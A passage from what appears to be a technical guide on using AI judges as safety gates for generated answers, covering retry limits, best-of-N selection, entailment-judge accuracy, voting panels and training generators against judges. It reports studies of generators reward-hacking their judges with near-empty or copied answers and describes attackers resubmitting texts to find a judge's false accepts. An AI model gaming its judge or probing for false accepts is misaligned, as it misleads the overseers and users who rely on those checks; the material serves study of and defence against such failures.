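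In the example, a gate with unlimited retries matches a gate that tries once only if the judge's false accept rate falls from 10% to 1%, which brings the share of bad releases back to 1.8%. With GPT-6 Astra's error rates on LLM-AggreFact claims, the same mix of questions gives 3.0% bad releases after one attempt and 8.8% after unlimited attempts.

The worst case is a question that the documents do not answer. Any substantive answer is then unsupported, so p is 0 and every release is a false accept. With f = 0.1 and ten independent attempts, the gate releases an unsupported answer 65% of the time. The builder can avoid this by having the generator reply that the documents do not cover the question. The gate needs a rule for that reply, since a judge that checks for a supporting passage may reject it and trigger more retries.

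### How many attempts are worth making

Another attempt is worth making if the good releases it adds outweigh the bad ones. In the example, the first attempt gives 55 good releases for each bad one, the second gives about 12, the third 2.6 and the fourth 0.8. If one bad release does as much harm as ten good ones do good, the builder should allow two attempts and then have the system refuse or refer the case to a person.

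Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this trade-off for computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Their judge was the set of tests supplied with HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. A much longer set of tests showed which accepted programs were correct. They drew 200 programs per task from each model, shuffled them 1,000 times, and each time released the first program that passed the short tests. A correct release earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and no release scored 0.

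When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. As in the example above, Stroebl and colleagues explain that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones got a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly on hard ones. The share of released programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain why.

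When a wrong program loses ten times as many points as a correct one earns, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models, according to a simplified calculation with two levels of difficulty, fitted to the HumanEval data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted values imply that a first attempt releases a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. That is about five correct programs for each wrong one, so even one attempt loses points on average.

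The tests in that calculation accept a quarter of the wrong programs. With a better judge or a better generator, further attempts can be worthwhile even when a bad release does more harm, as the 55 to 1 ratio in the example shows. The same method applies in either case. It estimates good and bad releases for each attempt, and stops when the ratio of good to bad falls below the number of good releases needed to offset one bad release.

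Iyengar's formula, in which the chance of success never falls as N grows, does not contradict this, because it counts a blocked answer as a failure, just like a wrong one. On that measure, a filter can look harmful. When an AI agent made one attempt at each software repair in a set, adding a judge with a cut-off of 0.5 lowered the share of correct repairs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good ones. The builder of a safety gate needs to count wrong releases separately.

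The two studies measure different error rates, so they also appear to disagree about which generators are riskier. Stroebl and colleagues mainly compare the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and report that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and finds that it rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

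A stronger model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often even when fewer of its accepted programs are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, 3.3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, 11.9% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, which is one reason to measure the judge again after changing the generator, as a later section explains.

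Retrying until something passes also spends most of the effort on the wrong questions. The average number of attempts per release is 1/s, which is 1.2 for the easy questions in the example and 7.1 for the hard ones. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when a fixed number of attempts must cover many problems, extra attempts help most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest set of problems, using a related model's past results to choose which ones to retry raised the share solved from 14% to 27%.

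That gain depended on a nearly perfect check and almost disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers. Bae studied mathematics, code and formal proofs, and makes no claim about learned judges or open-ended text. But the case for giving up early seems stronger for a safety gate than in the settings Bae studied, because the questions that take the most attempts also account for most of the bad releases.

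### Releasing the top-scoring candidate

A gate can also draw N drafts at once and release the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. With many drafts, the released one almost always scores near the very top of the scale, so as N grows, the result depends more on the judge's precision there and less on its average precision above a threshold.

The invented figures below show how much this can matter. In this example, the generator is right half the time, and precision is constant within each score band.

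| Judge's score | Share of good drafts | Share of bad drafts | Precision in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 89% | 8% | 92% |
| Below 0.80 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A gate that releases the first draft scoring at least 0.80 passes 90% of good drafts (τ = 0.9) and 10% of bad ones (f = 0.1), so its precision is 90% however many attempts it takes. Best-of-N, which releases the highest-scoring of N candidates, releases a good draft 50% of the time with one candidate, 85% with six, 83% with ten and 46% with a hundred. With enough candidates, the rate falls to 33%, the share of drafts in the top score band that are good.

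A real judge could have this flaw if it gives a few bad drafts unusually high scores. For example, a draft that copies a sentence from the source but leaves out its condition might score higher than a faithful paraphrase. Another judge might be almost always right about the drafts it scores highest, and then best-of-N would work better than taking the first accepted draft. The two judges could have the same overall error rate, so the auditor has to label a sample of the highest-scoring drafts to tell them apart.

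In Iyengar's data, one score that combines the outputs of many weak judges picked a right answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same score picked a right answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to an LLM judge.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when more candidates start to hurt. Suppose the scores of good and bad answers each follow a bell curve. If good answers have the higher average but bad answers are more spread out, good answers win small contests and bad ones win large contests. The best bad answer catches up with the best good one at roughly

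n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 points apart, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.5. A small change in the spread of the scores can therefore determine whether best-of-10 is safe.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models, which are models trained to rate answers, to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores were often more spread out, so the conditions under which extra candidates reduce accuracy are common. Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop early without being told which answers are correct. The method fits two bell curves to the scores for one question, treats the curve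 with the higher average as the correct answers, and estimates n*, the number of candidates at which to stop. With one reward model that was especially prone to this problem, the method improved accuracy on the questions where extra candidates reduced it.

That method would be hard to use in an entailment gate. It needs at least 32 candidates, many more than most chatbots could practically generate for one reply. Entailment probabilities also tend to cluster near 0 and 1 instead of forming bell curves. And if every draft is bad, the higher-scoring curve contains only the more convincing bad drafts.

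Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that results with few attempts generally cannot be used to predict results with many. They study both best-of-N and releasing the first accepted answer, and relate accuracy on each question to the judge's ROC curve, which plots τ against f as the threshold moves. In the invented example, someone who tested one to six candidates would see precision climb from 50% to 85%, with no sign that it later falls.

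They also prove that the two methods reach the same accuracy when computing power is unlimited. This fits the example if the builder uses the extra attempts to raise the threshold of the gate that accepts the first passing draft. That gate then also selects from the top band, with the same 33% precision. With a fixed amount of computing power, accepting the first draft above a threshold is more accurate. A builder with a good middle band and a doubtful top band should therefore leave the threshold unchanged.

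Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the retry ceiling differently. They measure a judge by τ − f, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. With unlimited retries and no other restriction, their formula for the shortfall from a perfect result simplifies to f(1 − p)/s, which equals 1 minus the ceiling τp/s.

Their main addition is a limit on how far released answers may depart from what the generator normally writes. Loosening a tight limit widens the gap between an imperfect judge and a perfect one. As the limit loosens further, the gap may shrink if the judge is good enough, and then it stays constant. Retrying until the judge accepts a draft imposes no such limit. On a hard question with s = 0.14, each kind of draft that the judge always accepts becomes about seven times as common among releases as in the generator's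 own output. If the judge favours vague claims, users will see many more vague answers than the generator would normally give.

### When someone searches for a false accept

An attacker trying to get a harmful text past the judge submits only bad texts and needs just one false accept. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad texts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false accept in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a false-accept rate of 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 attempts. To keep it to 1%, the judge could wrongly accept only about one bad text in 10,000.

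Independence is a rough assumption here too. If the judge always gives the same text the same verdict, an attacker learns nothing by resending it. An attacker who sees the scores can do much better than chance by keeping the changes that raise them, as the rewriting programs in the last section do. The builder can slow the search by limiting attempts per user and hiding the scores, though neither step lowers f.

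A judge with f = 1% can therefore be adequate when a good generator gets only one attempt, but it gives little protection against a determined attacker who can submit hundreds of texts. Training an ordinary generator against the judge can turn it into a similar search for texts that the judge wrongly accepts, as the next section explains.

### Measurements on entailment judges

Most of the evidence on retries comes from code and mathematics, where researchers can check the released outputs against a longer set of tests or a known answer. Direct measurements for entailment judges are few and mostly old. The most informative study is *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), which used five NLI models to choose among summaries of news articles.

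Each article had five candidate summaries from one system. The judge compared every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the article, kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averaged those probabilities. The summary with the highest average was selected. Online workers had marked which summaries were correct. The table covers the 107 articles that had at least one correct and one incorrect candidate.

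| How the summary was chosen | Incorrect summaries | Articles improved | Articles made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser's own first choice | 42.1% | – | – |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |

A perfect judge would have had an error rate of zero, and random choice would have given 50.7%. Decomposable attention classified 86.4% of SNLI pairs correctly but chose no better than chance. BERT removed only a third of the errors. Several judges replaced almost as many correct summaries with incorrect ones as incorrect summaries with correct ones.

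Falke and colleagues then had ESIM choose among 100 candidates for each of 100 other articles. Incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29, even though 100 candidates per article should have given a good judge plenty of correct summaries to choose from. The increase could easily be chance, and the two samples are not comparable, so this does not prove that the extra candidates did harm.

One article reported that a home built for a former prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary said that the home "was built for inspection". All five judges gave this summary an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT scored the correct version higher (99% against 96%). Best-of-N is most likely to release errors that score this high.

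The scoring rule also gives a false claim many chances to pass, because it keeps the highest probability across all the sentences in the article. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of sentence pairs independently, it would accept a false claim checked against a 30-sentence article 26% of the time. Builders who split long sources into pieces and accept a claim that any piece supports face the same problem, so they need to measure f on whole documents.

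Later studies also suggest that ordinary test scores poorly predict how well a model selects among candidates. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) tracked an NLI model during training and found that its accuracy on MNLI rose steadily, while its accuracy at choosing the correct summary from Falke and colleagues' pairs fluctuated widely. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) found that adding deliberately difficult pairs to the training data made NLI models better at choosing the correct summary.

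Selection can help when the judge suits the task. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), using entailment probability to choose among summaries from four systems raised the share of faithful summaries by almost 5 percentage points. But the chosen summaries shared fewer words with the human-written references, partly because three of the four systems scored much lower than the best one on that measure.

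All these judges and summarisers are far weaker than current ones. A more recent study, *Faithful by Design* (2026), found a weak rank correlation (0.30) between entailment scores and human ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries. According to the study, a summary can score well even if it describes a drug mechanism that the trial record never mentions. If such errors are as likely to score highly as correct text, best-of-N cannot remove them.

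The retry formula and the build-up of hard questions apply to entailment gates as well as to programming tests. A chatbot's questions probably also split into easy and hard, since its documents either answer a question clearly or do not. The best number of attempts can't be reused, however, because Stroebl and colleagues assume that their tests never reject a correct program. Entailment judges often reject good answers, which makes the first retry more valuable. Retrying also gives the generator more chances to produce an answer that the judge accepts but readers would dispute.

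Some errors will get past the judge however many candidates it checks. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers were correct. Some contained faulty reasoning, and generating more candidates did not significantly reduce the problem, because the automatic check covered only the final answer. An entailment judge has a similar limit when the source is out of date, since it will accept a faithful copy of a wrong rule.

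A builder can measure the effect of retries by logging the attempt number of every released answer, then labeling a few hundred answers released on the first attempt and a few hundred released on later ones. The labels must come from people or from a better check than the gate's own judge. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed their wrong programs if they had scored the programs with the same short tests they used to choose them.

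## Training a generator against the judge

Training changes what the generator writes, while retrying only selects among the drafts it already writes. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the generator answer many questions, uses the judge's score as a reward, and adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training can change p, τ and f, all of which the retry formula treats as fixed.

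Suppose 80% of a generator's drafts are good, 19% contain an unsupported claim and 1% are nearly empty, such as a lone heading. The judge accepts 90% of the good drafts, 10% of the unsupported ones and 99% of the nearly empty ones. In each round, the developer retrains the generator to reproduce the mix of drafts that the judge accepted. This multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

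| Rounds of training | Good | Unsupported | Nearly empty | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 14% |
| 1 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 99% |
| 50 | 41% | 0% | 59% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 99% |

The drafts released after unlimited retries have the mix in the second row, so retrying is equivalent to one round of this process. After ten rounds, the generator is better than at the start, but the judge accepts almost every bad draft it still writes. After a hundred, near-empty drafts have replaced the good ones, because the judge accepts 99% of near-empty drafts and only 90% of good ones. Real training is less regular, but it changes the generator in the same direction. For example, if the judge accepted drafts with apologies more often than others, the generator would learn to apologise.

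### An entailment reward for summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model that writes one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An NLI classifier supplied the reward. A second term penalised the model for drifting from the original summariser:

(1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × drift

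Drift here means the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The table compares the original summariser with two trained versions, which also differed in how randomly they sampled words during training.

| | Original | Stronger penalty (α = 0.2) | Weaker penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge finds the summary entailed | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
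| People find it fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People find it salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Training doubled the share of summaries that people rated as supported, but the judge became much worse at catching the remaining errors. Before training, people rejected 72.7% of the summaries and the judge rejected 36.1%, so the judge accepted at least half of the bad ones. After training with the weaker penalty, people rejected 43.4% and the judge 5.3%, so it accepted at least 88% of the bad ones. These figures are rough because people rated summaries of only 100 articles and rejected them for any slight flaw. Still, using the same classifier as a gate after training would catch very few of the remaining errors.

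Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had held a post of that kind, but the article did not mention it. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so the reward did not train the generator to stop making them.

Roit and colleagues also looked at 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training with the stronger penalty, nearly always from rejected to accepted. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as shortening "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to "arrested". In 13, it had used a broader description, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". One-way entailment permits both changes, as with the drug summary earlier. The smallest model also cut its summaries to half the normal length.

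### Rewards that pay for copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found a similar problem in longer answers based on retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of sentences that a trained checker found supported. A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied sentences and of those the model writes itself, the reward is

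R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Human annotators of RAGTruth labeled 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others as unsupported. At those rates, a model could raise its score from 87.8% to 98.1% by copying everything instead of nothing, without becoming more reliable in what it writes itself.

The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

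| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward rose in every case, but the answers contained fewer of the expected facts. Penalising drift or copying mostly led the model to another easy source of reward.

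Pham and colleagues then changed the training to reward a sentence only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and the model did not copy it. The training also compares each sentence with every other sentence sampled for the question, so an empty sentence no longer benefits from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. People who checked one model's answers found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%.

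This method has a drawback for a safety gate because it rewards supported sentences but never rewards declining to answer. The trained models therefore refuse less often, even when the passages do not contain the answer. The method's copying test also detects only runs of identical words, so a close paraphrase counts as original.

Other factuality rewards have needed similar additions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can score well with a detailed, accurate answer to a different question. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for length. But the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every extra reward term is one more thing for the generator to exploit.

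### Over-optimisation curves

The standard model of this effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models that rate replies to instructions. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained much smaller judges on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this large model. They then optimised a generator against a small judge and tracked how the large model scored the generator's replies.

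The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the large model's score followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each judge, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. The best place to stop is where the gain peaks, which is where its slope is zero. For best-of-N this is at d = α / 2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held at 60,000.

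Larger judges and more training data improved results. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A drift penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for generators trained directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

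More labels allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%.

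Neither study used an entailment judge, and both used a large model in place of human raters, so their curves show the general shape of the problem but not where it starts. Roit and colleagues' summaries were apparently still on the rising part of the curve, since people preferred the version that had drifted further. Pham and colleagues' model, trained on the reward alone, had clearly passed the peak. A builder cannot tell from the judge's score whether a generator is still improving or has passed the peak.

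### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case similar to the lone heading in the first example. The researchers were training a model with an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, that compared each answer with a reference answer. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it ended up writing stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge kept marking them correct.

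Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty answers to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted the answers, on average and in the worst combination of answer and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
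| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 near-empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary test would not have revealed this. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as the repaired judge did (kappa of 0.88 versus 0.90).

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 training examples, each the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong because such sentences seldom say anything of substance. None of them was among the ten test answers, so the judge learned more than a list of answers to reject. The last three rows show that most of the improvement came from training on ordinary graded answers, and that the extra examples mainly helped with the worst cases. Having the judge reason step by step and vote over five attempts did not reliably help,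 since it lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%.

Newer judges are not consistently safer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one near-empty answer on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the others.

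Lyu and colleagues also asked which weakness a generator finds first. A generator can learn a trick only if it sometimes uses the trick and the judge accepts the result, so they multiplied the rate of use by the rate of acceptance. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one. In the 12 main training runs where the generator exploited the judge, it always began with the trick that had the highest product. In six of those runs, the judge accepted a different trick more often.

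A judge's accuracy on normal answers was again a poor predictor of whether the generator would exploit it. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, and the less accurate judge in only one run. It never exploited a judge on easy problems, probably because correct answers already earned plenty of reward there. On hard problems, a trick answer that the judge accepted was often the only answer in its group to earn any reward, and the training method gave it about 2.6 times as much weight.

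The researchers planted the tricks by adding them to the generator's earlier training data, because their small model almost never produced them unprompted. Without planting, three runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation. The study is therefore better evidence about which weakness a generator exploits first than about how often exploitation happens. But Zhao and colleagues' model learned its stock phrases without planting.

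### Forecasters adjusted to be consistent

Optimising against a logical test can also raise the test score without improving much else. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the forecasting tests described earlier, in which a model must give compatible probabilities to related questions. They started with 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. GPT-4o turned these into sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation or paraphrase. An LLM judge then rejected any set that lacked the intended relation, for example if the second question's rules for deciding the outcome did not negate the first's.

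The researchers used ten kinds of check and scored violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If it gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the score is

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

This is 0 when a and b sum to one. It is about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, and Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failure at that value. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the websites. That figure includes any pairs that the judge wrongly accepted as negations.

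Forecasters that were more consistent overall also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the average violation and the forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the scoring method. The correlations for individual checks varied much more; for negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Some of the overall correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

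If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. To test this, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster. It asks GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, then replaces the two answers with the consistent pair that a trader would choose. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 become about 0.45 and 0.55. The researchers also repeated the process on the adjusted answers, for up to four rounds.

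When Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecaster's answers for negation or for paraphrases, it became more consistent on the check they had adjusted for. It did not reliably become more consistent on checks they had left out, or more accurate. This method changes the answers without training the model, but they warn that training a model for consistency could have the same result. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its answers carry no information. They suggest having an opposing model look for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail.

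### A check that never tests the meaning

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to translate engineering requirements into temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. The reward had three parts: points for a well-formed formula, points for a formula that a solver found to be neither a contradiction nor true in every case, and a penalty for a formula that needed repair. After training, 86.2% of the model's formulas passed these checks, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula.

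This looks like a generator that has learned to satisfy its judge instead of doing the task. The study's own comparison suggests otherwise:

| | Passes the checks | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Without the solver's reward | 73% | 18.2% |
| With the solver's reward | 86% | 27.8% |

The first pass rate can be calculated from the three rates that Quansah and Bonnah report for that version. Training against the checks raised both figures by a similar amount, so the gap between them grew only from 55 to 58 points. Most of the gap existed before the solver's reward was added, because the checks do not use the requirement. "If the alarm sounds until the door opens, the motor stops" and "The alarm sounds until the door's opening stops the motor" both pass, whichever the engineer meant. Misplaced scope of this kind made up 41% of the wrong formulas that passed in a sample of 100.

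To show that optimisation was causing harm, the researchers would have to find that the match rate fell during training while the pass rate rose. The study does show that a builder cannot use "verified" in this sense as evidence that a translation is faithful.

### Retraining the judge alongside the generator

Developers can respond by repeatedly labelling the generator's latest answers and retraining the judge on them, so that the judge's error rates describe the current generator. Roit and colleagues recount that Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries in 2020, repeatedly collecting people's ratings of new summaries and retraining the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) regards this approach as a successful answer to outdated judges, but warns that the generator and the judge can converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

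*V₁* (2026) describes one way joint training can fail. A single model learns both to write programs and to judge them, and test cases establish which programs are correct. If the model could earn its judging reward on pairs of wrong programs, it might learn to write empty programs, because they are easy to mark as wrong. The researchers therefore train the judge only on pairs that include at least one correct program. An entailment judge has no test cases to supply correct labels, so the fresh labels have to come from people or from a better judge, and the builder has to keep paying for them.

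A stronger judge may resist exploitation without retraining. Lyu and colleagues' generator never exploited xVerify, a small specialised judge that accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), generators trained against judges that answer without reasoning showed severe reward hacking, while those trained against reasoning judges scored well with both their training judge and a separate, larger one. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The scores jumped suddenly after 700 to 1,000 training steps, which could reflect better answers or a trick that works on both judges.

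Fixing one weakness at a time is less promising. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick a generator used, the generator switched to another, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

Retraining the judge also cannot help when it was right to accept a text, such as a copied sentence or a summary that drops a detail. People labelling those pairs under a one-way entailment rule would accept them too, so the retrained judge would keep rewarding them. To stop a generator from learning to write that way, the builder has to change the specification.

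## Strengthening the gate and keeping it measured

When a gate releases too many bad answers, the easiest fix is to add judges, because this requires no training. A team can also reset the threshold for its current generator or let the gate abstain on doubtful answers. Both need labelled examples, as does testing whether any fix worked.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three judges each accept 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three accepts 97.2% of the good drafts and 10.4% of the bad ones. If half the drafts are good, precision rises from 82% to 90%.

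Voting can also make a gate worse. We can rewrite the earlier formula for precision, with base rate b and acceptance rates τ for good drafts and f for bad ones, as

1 / (1 + ((1 − b)/b) × (f/τ))

Adding judges does not change b, so precision rises only if f/τ falls. A vote therefore helps when it multiplies the acceptance rate of good drafts by a larger factor than that of bad drafts.

Iyengar proves this condition and gives an example in which voting doesn't meet it. In the example, 60% of the bad answers each convince three quarters of judges, and the other 40% each convince one judge in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of bad answers on average. A large panel accepts nearly all of the first group and none of the second, so f rises from 47% to 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of good answers, τ stays at 90%. If 40% of all answers are good, precision then falls from 56% to 50%.

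Iyengar then tested the condition on the eight LLM judges described earlier, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Right answers released, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

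On MATH-500, many of the wrong answers fooled most of the judges, so a majority vote usually accepted them too. On GPQA, the vote removed a quarter of the false accepts, with the largest gain when the gate chose among 64 candidates. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted at least twice the actual gain on GPQA, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. A team should therefore test the panel itself instead of calculating its accuracy from the judges' separate scores.

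### Shared errors on entailment

Both of those tests involve reasoning problems with a known answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors on entailment. Nine models from seven companies labelled 1,000 of the contested MNLI pairs that have 100 human labels each. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as

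k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. However many similar judges a team added, the total could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. On the contested SNLI pairs, the panel did clearly worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using only one model per company did not help, and having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the MNLI pairs.

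These figures probably overstate the danger for a gate. People disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the panel's errors are defensible readings. On the pairs that every judge got wrong, about half of the mistakes were false verdicts of "contradiction", which would block a text rather than release it. But agreement among judges is still much weaker evidence than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of replies provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

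Judges that check whether a source supports a claim can also make the same mistakes on familiar claims that are missing from the source, because they have probably learned many of the same facts in training.

Before adding a second judge, a team should count how many of the first judge's false accepts the second one catches. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, Jev rejected only 4 of the 28 unsupported claims that GPT-6 Astra accepted. Requiring both to accept would lower the false accept rate from 14% to 12%, but raise the false reject rate from 27% to as much as 45%, depending on how many false rejects the two judges share. The added refusals could be a serious drawback, even though Jev costs almost nothing to run.

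### Resetting the threshold for a new generator

A gate can pass a larger share of wrong outputs as the generator improves, as we saw with the tests supplied with HumanEval. Across the 17 models in Iyengar's comparison, the rank correlation between a model's ability and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. It was 0.95 across ten models on a second programming benchmark. This is probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes, in cases that a short test doesn't cover.

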